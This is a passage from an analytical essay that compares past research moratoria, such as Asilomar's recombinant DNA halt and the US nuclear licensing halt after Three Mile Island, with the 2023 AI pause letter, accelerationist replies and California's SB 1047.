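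Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, had planned a riskier experiment, which would put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*. He postponed it after colleagues objected. When other scientists raised the general problem with the National Academy of Sciences, its president, Philip Handler, turned to Berg. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg gathered seven scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974, and the group drafted the letter. Its eleven signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the method with their colleagues.

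The scientists asked for a halt to only two types of experiment. Time's *DOOMSDAY* summarizes these as experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. In their letter, the scientists asked researchers only to think carefully before starting a third type, which joined other animal DNA to bacterial DNA, and all other work could continue.

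The moratorium's scope was defined more tightly than the condition for ending it. Berg and colleagues asked scientists to hold off until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards and there was "some resolution of the outstanding questions." That condition alone could have justified waiting for decades. But the signatories also called for an international conference early the next year, which gave people who wanted to resume a date and a place to make their case. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine reports that everyone observed the moratorium and calls it the first voluntary one in the history of science.

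The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, California, with about 150 scientists by the library's count and 134 by Time's. The scientists replaced the halt with a sliding scale of precautions. Experiments that looked more dangerous required better-sealed laboratories and bacteria less able to survive outside them. A few kinds of experiment, such as those with DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, stayed off limits. The halt had lasted seven months for most of the suspended work.

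In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this scale into detailed guidelines with four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice (P1) to a sealed suite with airlocks (P4). The guidelines bound anyone the agency funded, and companies could follow them voluntarily. That summer the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a P3 laboratory, imposed its own three-month halt on the riskier experiments and later extended it. A panel of local residents with no stake in the research heard evidence from both sides, and in February 1977 the council let the work proceed under rules slightly stricter than the federal ones. So politicians also lifted a halt, not only scientists who had an interest in doing so.

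The NIH relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978 and several times afterwards, until most laboratory experiments needed no approval in advance. It did so partly because researchers had found ways to test whether the feared dangers were real. One team, working at the highest level of containment, put the complete DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. Tiny doses of the virus itself infect mice, but the altered bacteria almost never passed the infection on. Reviews of the laboratory strain of *E. coli* also concluded that it survives poorly in the gut and would be very hard to turn into an epidemic germ.

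Commercial work began before the guidelines were relaxed. Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded Genentech in April 1976, two months before the guidelines appeared. Its scientists and their academic partners made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and American regulators approved it as a medicine in October 1982. The rules delayed some researchers. A rival group from Harvard, which was working with natural human DNA, needed a P4 laboratory and had to borrow one at a British military site, where the experiment failed. Genentech's team had built its insulin genes chemically, and the guidelines did not cover synthetic DNA. The rules may have influenced which group made insulin first, but they didn't stop the work. Nobody can say whether insulin would have arrived sooner without them.

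### Asilomar as a model

People who want an AI pause like the example of recombinant DNA because the halt was short and an industry followed. But James Watson, who signed the letter calling for the halt, later regretted it and thought the alarm had burdened researchers needlessly. Other critics object that the organisers limited the agenda to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings. In their view, the scientists answered the question they were best placed to answer and kept the public out of the others. Such a halt ends quickly partly because the people who imposed it also decide when they have done enough.

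Berg doubted that the method would transfer. He pointed out in *Nature* in 2008 that most of the researchers at Asilomar had worked for public institutions and could speak freely, whereas many of their successors worked for companies. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* makes a similar point about AI, whose leading companies are competing for market dominance before they sell shares. It argues that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do.

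The contrast is real but slightly overstated. Stanford applied for a patent on the Cohen and Boyer method in November 1974, during the moratorium, so someone already expected to make money from it. But no company yet stood to lose customers every week the halt lasted.

The good outcome also doesn't show that the halt was necessary. The feared epidemics never came, which fits both Watson's view that the danger was imaginary and the view that containment worked. This matters less to the motte-and-bailey charge than it might seem, because Berg and his colleagues told the whole profession at once that they wanted a halt and wanted the science to continue, and they got both.

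### American reactors before and after Three Mile Island

American utilities ordered about 250 reactors, with orders peaking in 1973, but later cancelled every one ordered after that year. The cost of the reactors they built rose steeply. In *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008), the Congressional Budget Office compared the costs of 75 plants at 2006 prices, excluding interest. Plants begun in 1966 and 1967 cost about $1,300 per kilowatt of capacity, roughly double the original estimates. Those begun in 1974 and 1975 cost about $4,800, nearly four times the estimates. Reactors that opened in the early 1970s typically took five or six years to build, while many that opened in the late 1980s took more than ten.

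On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The operators misread their instruments, believed the reactor had too much water, and cut back the emergency supply. About half of the core melted. Little radiation escaped, and most later studies found no clear effect on the health of people nearby.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, stopped issuing operating licences while it worked out what had gone wrong. It allowed one new reactor to run tests at low power in February 1980 and gave another a full-power licence that August. The official halt therefore lasted about a year or a little longer. The commission lifted it after turning the lessons of the accident into new requirements for equipment, training and emergency plans.

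Builders finished the reactors they had already begun, but utilities ordered no new ones. The number in operation peaked at 112 in 1990, and nuclear power's share of American electricity rose from about 11% at the time of the accident to about 20%. By the time the commission approved two more reactors in 2012, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, builders had lost much of the skill and supply chain of the 1970s. The first opened in 2023, about seven years late, and the cost of the project had more than doubled, to over $30 billion.

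### What stopped the orders

Regulation raised costs. During the 1970s, new rules on earthquakes, fires, pipes and backup systems often came in when a plant was half built, so workers had to tear out finished sections and rebuild them. The Shoreham plant on Long Island was an extreme case. It cost over $5 billion, many times the first estimate, and never sold power commercially because state and county officials did not accept that people could evacuate the island.

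Orders for nuclear plants first collapsed four or five years before the accident at Three Mile Island, which counts against blaming the accident or the rules that followed it. Demand for electricity grew by about 7% a year until the oil crisis of 1973, and then growth fell by more than half. Utilities that had planned for the old rate had more plants on order than they could use, and they cancelled coal plants as well as nuclear ones.

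Higher interest rates made every delay more expensive. Suppose a utility borrows the money for a plant evenly over the construction period, and interest builds up until the plant opens. Over a five-year build at 5%, interest adds about 14% to the cost. Doubling the construction time raises that to 30%, raising the rate to 12% instead brings it to 37%, and doing both brings it to 93%. Because the delay and the higher rate amplify each other's effect, there is no single correct way to divide the extra cost between regulation and the central bank.

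*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes more than half of the rise in nuclear construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" items such as the supervision of labour. It also finds that the cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and that safety rules explain only part of that increase. Regulators may still bear some responsibility for the soft costs, since a rule that changes halfway through a job creates work for supervisors. But these findings make it hard to believe that safety rules alone ended the industry.

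### Two lessons from one industry

Accelerationists usually blame regulation for the halt of nuclear power. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen traced the precautionary principle, the idea that a new technology should be shown to be safe before it is widely used, to efforts to stop civilian nuclear power. He thought stopping it was perhaps the worst mistake Western society had made in his lifetime. If he is right, advocates of AI safety rules may end an industry without asking for a ban, even if their promises of progress are sincere.

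Safety advocates blame accidents for nuclear power's decline. Nuclear power kills far fewer people per unit of energy than coal does, they say, but voters remember Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. They conclude that anyone who wants AI to advance for decades should accept safety measures now, because a catastrophe would bring a longer and cruder halt than any precaution would. This is the most ambitious form of the pro-growth argument for safety, since it presents even a pause as a way to speed up AI progress in the long run.

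The details of Three Mile Island support part of that argument. In September 1977, a relief valve had stuck open in the same way at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators had also cut back the emergency cooling. Engineers at the manufacturer wrote memos urging clearer instructions, but nobody passed the warning to the operators in Pennsylvania, although sharing an incident report would have cost almost nothing. The Kemeny Commission, which investigated the accident for the president, also criticized the regulator for concentrating on large equipment failures and neglecting the people in the control room. The industry had plenty of rules but still failed to make sure that operators learned from earlier incidents.

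After the accident, the utilities set up a body to inspect plants and share information about what went wrong. American reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum output around 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s. Better safety practice was one reason for the increase. The plants had far fewer unplanned shutdowns, which lose money and frighten people.

The claim that accidents cause longer halts than precautions has some support from other countries too. Italy closed its reactors after Chernobyl. Japan shut down all its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and by 2025 it had restarted only fourteen of the original 54. The biologists' precautionary pause, by comparison, lasted seven months, and the delay in Cambridge was similar.

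But the comparison leaves out counterexamples on both sides. Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 Max after two crashes killed 346 people, and let it fly again in the United States after twenty months, once Boeing had corrected the software and the training. Many governments ban human cloning and the editing of genes that children would inherit, and those precautions show no sign of ending. Accidents also tend to happen where the danger is real, which may itself justify a longer halt. The nuclear accidents that turned the public against reactors all happened at civilian plants, while navies went on building reactors for submarines. An AI disaster could likewise stop civilian products and leave military projects running.

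### What made some halts end

Whether an accident came first matters less than other differences between the histories. This table also includes Germany's halt of March 2011, which the government announced after Fukushima as a three-month measure.

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | US reactor licensing, 1979 | German reactors, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who imposed it** | Scientists who used the method | The safety regulator | The federal government |
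| **What stopped** | Two types of experiment | New operating licences | The oldest reactors |
| **Release condition** | A conference on the hazards, then containment | New requirements based on the accident | A three-month safety review |
| **Commercial rivals** | Almost none yet | Utilities, mostly with local monopolies | Utilities that could sell other power |
| **How long it lasted** | Seven months | About a year | The reactors never reopened |

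Germany's experience shows that an end date is a weak guarantee that a halt will be temporary. An earlier government had planned to phase out nuclear power, but Chancellor Angela Merkel had extended the reactors' lives only months before Fukushima. When the three-month halt ended, a large political coalition wanted the closures to be permanent, and Germany shut its last three reactors in 2023. A six-month pause, like the one proposed in the 2023 AI letter, could also outlast its term if enough people wanted it to by then.

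A testable condition for lifting a halt helps more, because people who want to resume the work then have something they can show. The biologists could feed altered bacteria to mice, but nobody has an equally good experiment for a superintelligence. In its 2022 essay on slowing down AI, AI Impacts suggested not building world-ending machines, at least while it remains ambiguous how dangerous they would be. That is a sensible reason to wait, but people could disagree for decades about whether the ambiguity had cleared.

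### Would AI development restart?

Katja Grace, who wrote that essay, has since argued in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that if people stopped AI development, the risk of their not restarting it "for an extremely long time is low". She compares the opposite worry to a burning man who refuses to let anyone put out the fire in case he can never get warm again. She reasons that people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is so valuable, and that those who insist on going ahead now are assuming that future generations will be much less capable of acting than they are. She admits that she may be missing something, because the worry seems so strange to her.

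Recombinant DNA fits her argument well because researchers wanted to resume and never lost the skills, and those who had imposed the halt were among the most eager to end it. Her argument fits American nuclear power poorly, because 34 years passed between one construction approval and the next, even though the regulator lifted its halt within about a year and people still knew what reactors were for. People wanted electricity, and coal and gas could provide it without reactors. A gap that long would also make the loss from delay in the break-even formula far larger than the 2% in the earlier example.

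Whether AI has a substitute of that kind depends on what the halt covers. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that companies could stop building more powerful models while everyone kept using today's, which could still transform science and medicine. People would therefore give up less in a halt. This also weakens Grace's case a little, because people who steadily benefit from existing AI may feel no hurry to take a risk on the next kind. Existing American reactors produced more and more power after 1979, but this did not lead to new orders.

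wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, makes the financial case against Grace. On this account two forces drive AI, the steady improvement of computer chips and a surge of investment. Investment depends on momentum, so a pause would probably scare off the money and bring on an "AI winter", with only the chips still improving. The nuclear history supports the part about momentum, since utilities and their lenders did not come back when the licences did. But better chips would make a later attempt cheaper, whereas each delay made reactors more expensive. Even if the money left, then, the sum needed to start again would probably shrink, and Grace's claim would be safer for AI than it was for nuclear power.

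Competition between companies also pushes towards a restart, so the danger when an AI company pauses its own work is that the pause ends too soon. AI companies can take one another's customers, which few American utilities could do in the 1970s. 80,000 Hours describes how OpenAI stopped its largest training run for a few weeks in 2026 to tighten security and run more tests on its model Astra. The outside testers said they could not tell whether the model was safe, but the company released it anyway.

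A company could plan for both dangers. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a leading laboratory unilaterally stop training more capable models, and resume if its example does not persuade others to stop. Its researchers would keep their jobs and move to safety work and products, so the company would still have the people it needed to restart, unlike the American nuclear industry. Irving concedes that such conditions are difficult because someone has to judge from ambiguous evidence whether rivals are really responding, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

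A worldwide moratorium on frontier AI would be harder to end than any of these earlier halts. While American utilities stopped ordering reactors, France built more than fifty, so Americans could look abroad to see what they were missing. When Cambridge halted recombinant DNA research, biologists elsewhere kept working, and the city could see that no epidemic followed. If every country stopped developing frontier AI together, nobody would be left to show that the next system was safe or what people were losing by waiting.

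## The 2023 pause letter

The best-known call for a moratorium on frontier AI is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute is a think tank focused on large-scale risks from technology. Its staff wrote the letter after consulting AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the other signatories learned of it only when the institute asked them to sign. By 5 May 2023, the letter had 27,565 signatures.

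### What the institute asked for

The Future of Life Institute asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but stated that this was not "a pause on AI development in general". Companies could keep selling their existing models, and the institute wanted researchers to continue making those models safer and more accurate. The letter did not define "more powerful". The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, suggested limiting the computation used in a training run and noted that very few developers could train such large models.

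The pause proposed in the letter would begin immediately, last "at least 6 months" and include all key actors, in a way that outsiders could verify. If it could not be put in place quickly, governments would impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. Companies would also work with policymakers on new regulators, the tracking of large pools of computing power, and legal liability for harm.

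The institute never specified when training could resume. The closest it came was to say that the safety protocols should make any system that follows them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". A footnote cites the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, as a precedent, but those rule out only an "unreasonable safety risk". A new car meets the OECD's standard even though thousands of people will die in cars this year, whereas nobody knows how to show that a frontier model is safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

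The letter ends by promising "a flourishing future with AI". It says that people have built powerful systems and can enjoy an "AI summer" in which they reap the rewards and society has time to adapt. The FAQ comes closer to the pro-growth argument for safety. It cites Asilomar to argue that stepping back can build trust between scientists and society and so "accelerate progress".

One organisation therefore made both of the claims that critics call incompatible, which meets the Speaker test. The claims are consistent because the promised "AI summer" depends on existing models, while the halt covered models not yet trained. The institute also disclosed both claims, since any legislator who read the whole letter learned of the halt and the promise together. It is harder to judge whether the institute retreated under attack, and the answer depends on what it meant by six months.

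### "At least 6 months"

The phrase has two readings, and the letter gives some support to each.

| | A short delay | An open-ended halt |
|---|---|---|
| **What ends it** | The calendar, in about September 2023 | Protocols that make new systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt |
| **Support in the text** | Six months is the only period in the letter | The words "at least", and the demand for confidence before anyone builds powerful AI |
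| **Main objection** | Nobody could write such protocols so quickly | Nobody may ever be able to write them |

The institute's historical examples also mix temporary pauses with lasting restrictions. A footnote to the letter lists technologies that society has paused: human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics, and gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. The American government lifted a 2014 pause on funding some gain-of-function work after three years, but the other restrictions remain. The FAQ, by contrast, cited the short halt that ended at Asilomar.

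The FAQ also dropped the words "at least" and described the request as a pause "for 6 months". It said six months was too short for other countries to catch up, but when asked what could be achieved in that time, it acknowledged that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer". The FAQ therefore used a six-month pause to answer the worry about foreign rivals and a longer one to make the programme look feasible.

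This is the closest the institute came to a motte-and-bailey, although the easily defended claim here was a brief delay, not that safety helps progress. The evidence is weak. Both answers appear on the same page, and they are compatible if the pause was meant to start work that would continue after training resumed. The institute also kept asking for the pause while defending it.

The ambiguity worried some people who were deciding whether to sign. One of them did not believe that any audit or protocol could prove a future AI safe beyond a reasonable doubt, and imagined what would happen if the letter succeeded. The companies would agree on some protocols and announce that these met the standard. A signatory who then objected that no such protocols existed would have to explain why they had signed a letter implying that experts could find them in six months. The companies would have good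 reason not to trust that person's public statements again.

Another reader answered that the letter called for a pause of "at least" six months, so someone who thought the protocols impossible could still sign it to support an indefinite pause. The doubter accepted this but still declined to sign, mainly because of the threat of a government moratorium. Signing on those grounds would be consistent, but newspapers were reporting a six-month pause, so anyone who signed in the hope of an indefinite one had a reason to say so publicly.

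Newspapers did drop the qualification. Fortune reported in March that the signatories wanted "a six-month moratorium". Two months later the Los Angeles Times (2023) described the letter as "seeking a pause in AI development", although the institute had expressly said that the letter was not. Hedge drift therefore made the halt sound shorter than the letter allowed and much broader than it proposed.

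### One sentence about extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which people often confuse with the pause letter. The statement holds that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers wanted to open up discussion and show how many experts took the danger seriously. In their announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, they also hoped to move the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public will consider.

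The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) quotes its director, Dan Hendrycks, calling for guardrails, institutions and global cooperation. He did not ask anyone to stop training models, and the statement does not imply that they should. Governments, for example, try to prevent pandemics with vaccines and disease surveillance while letting medical research continue. In terms of the break-even formula, a signatory believes p₀, the risk of building now, is too high to ignore. But the value of a pause depends on how far the delay would lower that risk, which the statement does not address. Someone who thinks a pause would make AI more dangerous can therefore sign the statement and still campaign against pauses.

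The second premise of the motte-and-bailey charge is that advocates want a halt "or" predict extinction. Because of the "or", a critic can count everyone who signed the extinction statement as a supporter of the halt, even though the signatories described extinction as a risk and did not predict it.

At least six prominent people signed both texts, including Bengio, Russell, the computer scientist Andrew Barto, and Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI. Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the letter but are not among the first fifty names on the statement. Those fifty include Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, and the heads of three leading developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. None of these four is on the Future of Life Institute's list of the letter's most prominent signatories, and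 the institute would hardly have left them out if they had signed. The list does include several Google DeepMind researchers.

A chief executive who warned of extinction and rejected the pause had an obvious commercial interest in doing so. The Los Angeles Times asked in its headline whether the statement was a marketing ploy. That suspicion is the reverse of the motte-and-bailey charge, because those who hold it think the alarm is a pretence and the wish to keep building is sincere.

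### Andreessen's answer

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote two essays in 2023 that became the standard accelerationist reply. In June, *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) called the development and spread of AI "a moral obligation". Andreessen conceded that many technologies had led to bad outcomes and that a moral panic may start from a legitimate concern. But he thought the panic over AI had inflated such concerns into hysteria, and that various people were using the panic to demand new restrictions.

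Andreessen sorted those people into "Baptists" and "bootleggers", after the two groups that gained from the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists sincerely believed that drink was ruining society, and bootleggers got rich by selling it illegally. In his account, AI's Baptists sincerely fear extinction, and its bootleggers are chief executives who want regulation to keep out smaller competitors. He would expect the Baptists to pass a lie-detector test. Their sincerity contradicts the motte-and-bailey charge, which depends on the advocates hiding something.

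Later in the essay he questioned the Baptists' motives after all. He suggested that some were paid to be "doomers", and that those who build AI while warning against it were boasting about the importance of their work. "Watch their actions, not their words," he advised. That advice implies that people who build AI don't really want a halt.

Andreessen also described the Baptists as demanding restrictions ranging from a ban on AI development to airstrikes on data centres. That passage links to a New York Times report on the pause letter, which did not call for such a ban, and to Yudkowsky's article in *Time*. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated the essay, objected that Yudkowsky was hardly a typical critic of AI, yet Andreessen went on to treat his extreme position as the one critics shared. Scott Alexander's term "weak-manning" describes this well.

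In October, Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* argued that AI could prevent deaths from causes such as car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire, so "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and it called deaths that AI would have prevented had it not been held back "a form of murder" (quoted in TechRadar). Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) took this to cover any pause. The manifesto's list of ideas hostile to technology, reproduced in 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”*, includes "trust and safety" and "risk management" as well as "existential risk", so Andreessen was attacking the motte as well as the bailey.

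Delaying AI can lead to deaths. Fortune asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine, but the letter would have delayed a general model stronger than GPT-4, which might have helped with both. About 31 million people die every six months. If the model would have prevented 1% of all deaths, a six-month delay would lead to roughly 310,000 deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people. Counting only lives, the pause would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 26,000. Even if the model would have prevented every death, the threshold would be only about 1 in 260.

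Andreessen would reject the calculation because he thinks the chance is effectively zero. In the June essay he argued that AI is code that people own and control, and that it won't come alive any more than a toaster will. His verdict on delay depends on that claim about risk, because without it, the lives that AI might save don't show that slowing AI down is wrong.

### The four tests applied to the accuser

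Andreessen's critics have accused him of something very like a motte-and-bailey, in which the mild claim is that technology is good and the bold one is that nobody should slow any AI development. Pixel Envy's *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’* observed that anyone can agree that progress is good, but that this "most general and defensible interpretation" is not the point of the essay. The 404 Media article called the manifesto an attack on a straw man. Its writer expressed love for hammers, indoor plumbing and the Nintendo Switch, but still wanted a say in how companies use AI.

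Andreessen openly makes both claims in the same document. They are compatible, although the mild one does little to support the bold one. Gary Marcus, who had founded two AI companies and signed the pause letter, also called himself a techno-optimist in *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*. For him, optimism meant working on the risks so that the promised benefits would arrive.

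The best evidence of a retreat by Andreessen is his firm's summary of *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, a podcast with his business partner that the firm reposted in January 2026. The summary presents the manifesto as arguing that technology can be a force for growth, progress and abundance, and omits its claim about murder. But the summary is not a reply to a critic, so it does not meet the Retreat test. The same standard clears the institute of most of the charge, and it clears Andreessen as well.

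He comes closer to what Shackel called "Motte, therefore Bailey". Within a few sentences of the manifesto, he moves from claiming that AI can save lives to claiming that any slowing of it kills. He doesn't rely on the benefits alone, because he also argues separately in the June essay that the risk is imaginary. But a reader of the manifesto's passage on deaths could still think that AI's ability to save lives proves that any slowing of it kills.

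### Would the pause have made AI safer?

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who took the danger seriously, made a more careful objection in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), arguing that a pause would raise the risk of catastrophe. If she is right, the break-even cost of a delay is negative. A repost on LessWrong introduced her essay as a response to the open letter.

Like Barnett and his co-writers, she thought that developers make AI safer by finding and fixing faults in real systems. A pause would limit alignment researchers, who try to make AI do what people intend, to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought they could already align fairly well. She expected a repeat of the years before 2020, when safety researchers had no general-purpose model to study and relied on theory. She thought this work had achieved very little and had spread misleading ideas.

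Like Bostrom, she worried that chips, which the letter did not cover, would keep improving during a pause. Their performance for a given price had been doubling every two and a half years. At that rate, chips would be 16 times better value after ten years and 256 times after twenty, and developers could use all the improvement at once. But six months would improve them by only about 15%, so her hardware argument is strong against an open-ended halt but weak against a short delay.

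Finally, Belrose distinguished the ideal pause from the one governments would probably adopt. She doubted that every important country would join. If some stayed out, she argued, illegal laboratories would rent computers there, and the decision to lift the pause would become a political fight that had little to do with the state of safety research.

Another contributor to the same debate called this a giant straw man. The critic argued that hardly anyone wanted a few countries to stop for a while and then remove all limits. In the critic's account, the serious proposals treated a halt as a stopgap while governments negotiated lasting international rules, which would let developers build powerful systems once they had shown them to be safe. The critic did not support an immediate pause, because nobody could yet monitor or enforce one.

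Belrose answered that calling a pause a stopgap does not guarantee that a treaty will follow, and that advocates should consider what happens if none does. She also opposed a successful global pause, and her estimates in the discussion support that position. She put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI at 1–2%, and the chance of tyranny at 30–40% if enforcement of a worldwide pause succeeded.

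The critic can fairly complain that Belrose straw-manned the critic's own proposal, which she treated as likely to turn into something worse. The complaint is less fair as a defence of the letter. The institute did ask for new regulators and for a pause that included all key actors, but it wanted the pause to start immediately, without waiting for a treaty, and had no plan for lifting it gradually. Belrose explicitly presented her account of what would become of that request as a forecast.

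In the comments on her essay, she made a motte-and-bailey charge against the "orthogonality thesis", the idea that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. She wrote that people defend it as a claim about what is logically possible, then act as if they had shown that the AI systems people actually build will have goals unrelated to their intelligence. She did not accuse the letter's supporters of hiding their aims.

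### After the letter

No government imposed a moratorium, and the leading companies went on to train and release models more powerful than GPT-4. In July 2023 Musk, the letter's most famous signatory, announced his own AI company, xAI. The announcement gave cynics a reason to think he had mainly wanted his rivals to stop, though a person can consistently want everyone to stop and refuse to stop alone. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* similarly complained that safety advocates in general often push for slower development of AI but "push for developing it nonetheless".

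Opponents continued to use the letter against people who had nothing to do with it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz refused to sign it, though he was initially glad it existed, and he later signed the extinction statement. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, which he wrote in 2025 when the same institute called for a ban on superintelligence, he described his early approval as a mistake. He wrote that opponents had for years used the letter "as a club" against anyone who suggested that advanced AI might be dangerous. They claimed that such a person must have wanted the 2023 pause or want one now, which he said was usually false.

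Mowshowitz has a stake in the dispute and did not count cases, but his own record is a clear counterexample to the inference he describes. So are the records of Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who warned of extinction but did not join the call for a pause. Even a name on an early copy of the letter was weak evidence that the person had signed, because pranksters had added people who never did, and the institute had to verify the names at the top of its list.

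## California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, or SB 1047. Wiener identifies as pro-AI, pro-innovation and pro-open-source, according to *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024). Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley in Congress, objected to the bill. Wiener replied in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that innovation and public safety were "complementary".

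Some of the bill's backers had warned that AI might wipe out humanity, and one supporter, the Future of Life Institute, had published the 2023 pause letter. Some critics argued that these beliefs were a reason to distrust the bill, even if its text was moderate.

### What developers would have had to do

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which both houses passed in late August, applied to "covered models". These were models whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. The bill also applied to companies that trained such a model further, if the extra training was large enough and cost more than $10 million. Wiener told a Senate committee that the largest models of early 2024 had probably used about 10^25 operations, so the bill was aimed at the next generation.

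The bill required developers to guard against "critical harm". The main examples were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes that an AI committed with little human oversight. Harm that relied on information an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, build a way to shut it down, and publish a safety plan that described the developer's tests and the conditions for a shutdown. Before release, the developer had to run the tests and put safeguards in place. Outside auditors would check the developer's compliance every year from 2026. The shutdown duty covered only models the developer controlled, not copies that other people had downloaded. The bill also protected whistleblowers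 and proposed a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for researchers who could not afford their own.

The state attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules. If a violation caused injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, apart from any damages.

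Early drafts of the bill required a safety plan that gave "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe, so a developer would have needed grounds for confidence that its model was safe. The final text required "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law, so a developer who took sensible precautions would comply even if something later went wrong. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) concluded that the change probably made the bill less rigorous but more predictable, because courts have centuries of experience with reasonable care. Both standards are weaker than the pause letter's "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

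| | Draft of 16 April 2024 | Final text, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance | More than 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million |
| **Training** | Forbidden while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained | Allowed once the developer had a safety plan and safeguards |
| **Release** | Forbidden while an unreasonable risk remained | Forbidden while an unreasonable risk remained |
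| **Official guidance** | Developers had to implement it | Developers had to consider it |
| **Lying about compliance** | Perjury, which is a crime | A civil matter |

### Whether the bill contained a pause

The April draft of SB 1047 would have barred developers from training a covered model as long as there was an unreasonable risk that someone, or the model itself, could use its dangerous abilities to cause critical harm. This was a halt that would end once the risk was no longer unreasonable, although each developer would have judged the risk for itself, one model at a time. It resembles the earlier calculation, in which developers build safe systems immediately and delay only the dangerous ones, so someone who wanted rapid progress could consistently support it.

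Industry groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce attacked a different clause. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), they thought the bill required developers to certify a model as safe before training it. Since nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, they concluded that the bill would prevent all frontier training. The committee replied that developers only had to determine whether they could rule out dangerous capabilities. It expected that most could not, but those developers could still train the model under safeguards.

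That reply was correct that the industry groups had misread the clause they named. But it left out the bill's separate ban on training while an unreasonable risk remained, which the committee had listed in its own summary. This ban justified the groups' worry, because a developer unable to test a model in advance might have found it hard to show that the risk was reasonable.

By August, the bill no longer included that ban. A developer could train and study a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but could not release it or use it for other purposes. The rule might still have discouraged some training, since few companies would spend $100 million on a model they did not expect to be able to release.

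The final text also might have let a court stop a training run. It mentioned a duty to take reasonable care to avoid "producing" a model with an unreasonable risk, which a judge might have applied to training. The attorney general could ask for an injunction against a violation, and the required shutdown capability extended to training. But any such order would have applied to a particular company that had broken the law, and no clause could have halted frontier development across the industry.

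### The sponsors and what they believed

In California, outside organisations can sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to write and promote it. SB 1047's three sponsors were the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which wanted the benefits of AI to be shared widely. Scott Alexander told the bill's story from the supporters' side on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, relying on anonymous sources. He thought the Center had supplied technical expertise and the economic group had contributed CalCompute as part of a deal.

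Dean Ball, an opponent of the bill, attributed a larger role to the Center, writing that it and its director, Dan Hendrycks, had drafted SB 1047 "in all but name". He called Hendrycks the "intellectual driving force" behind the bill. Brian Chau, who campaigned against the bill, reproduced the passage in his newsletter, From the New World.

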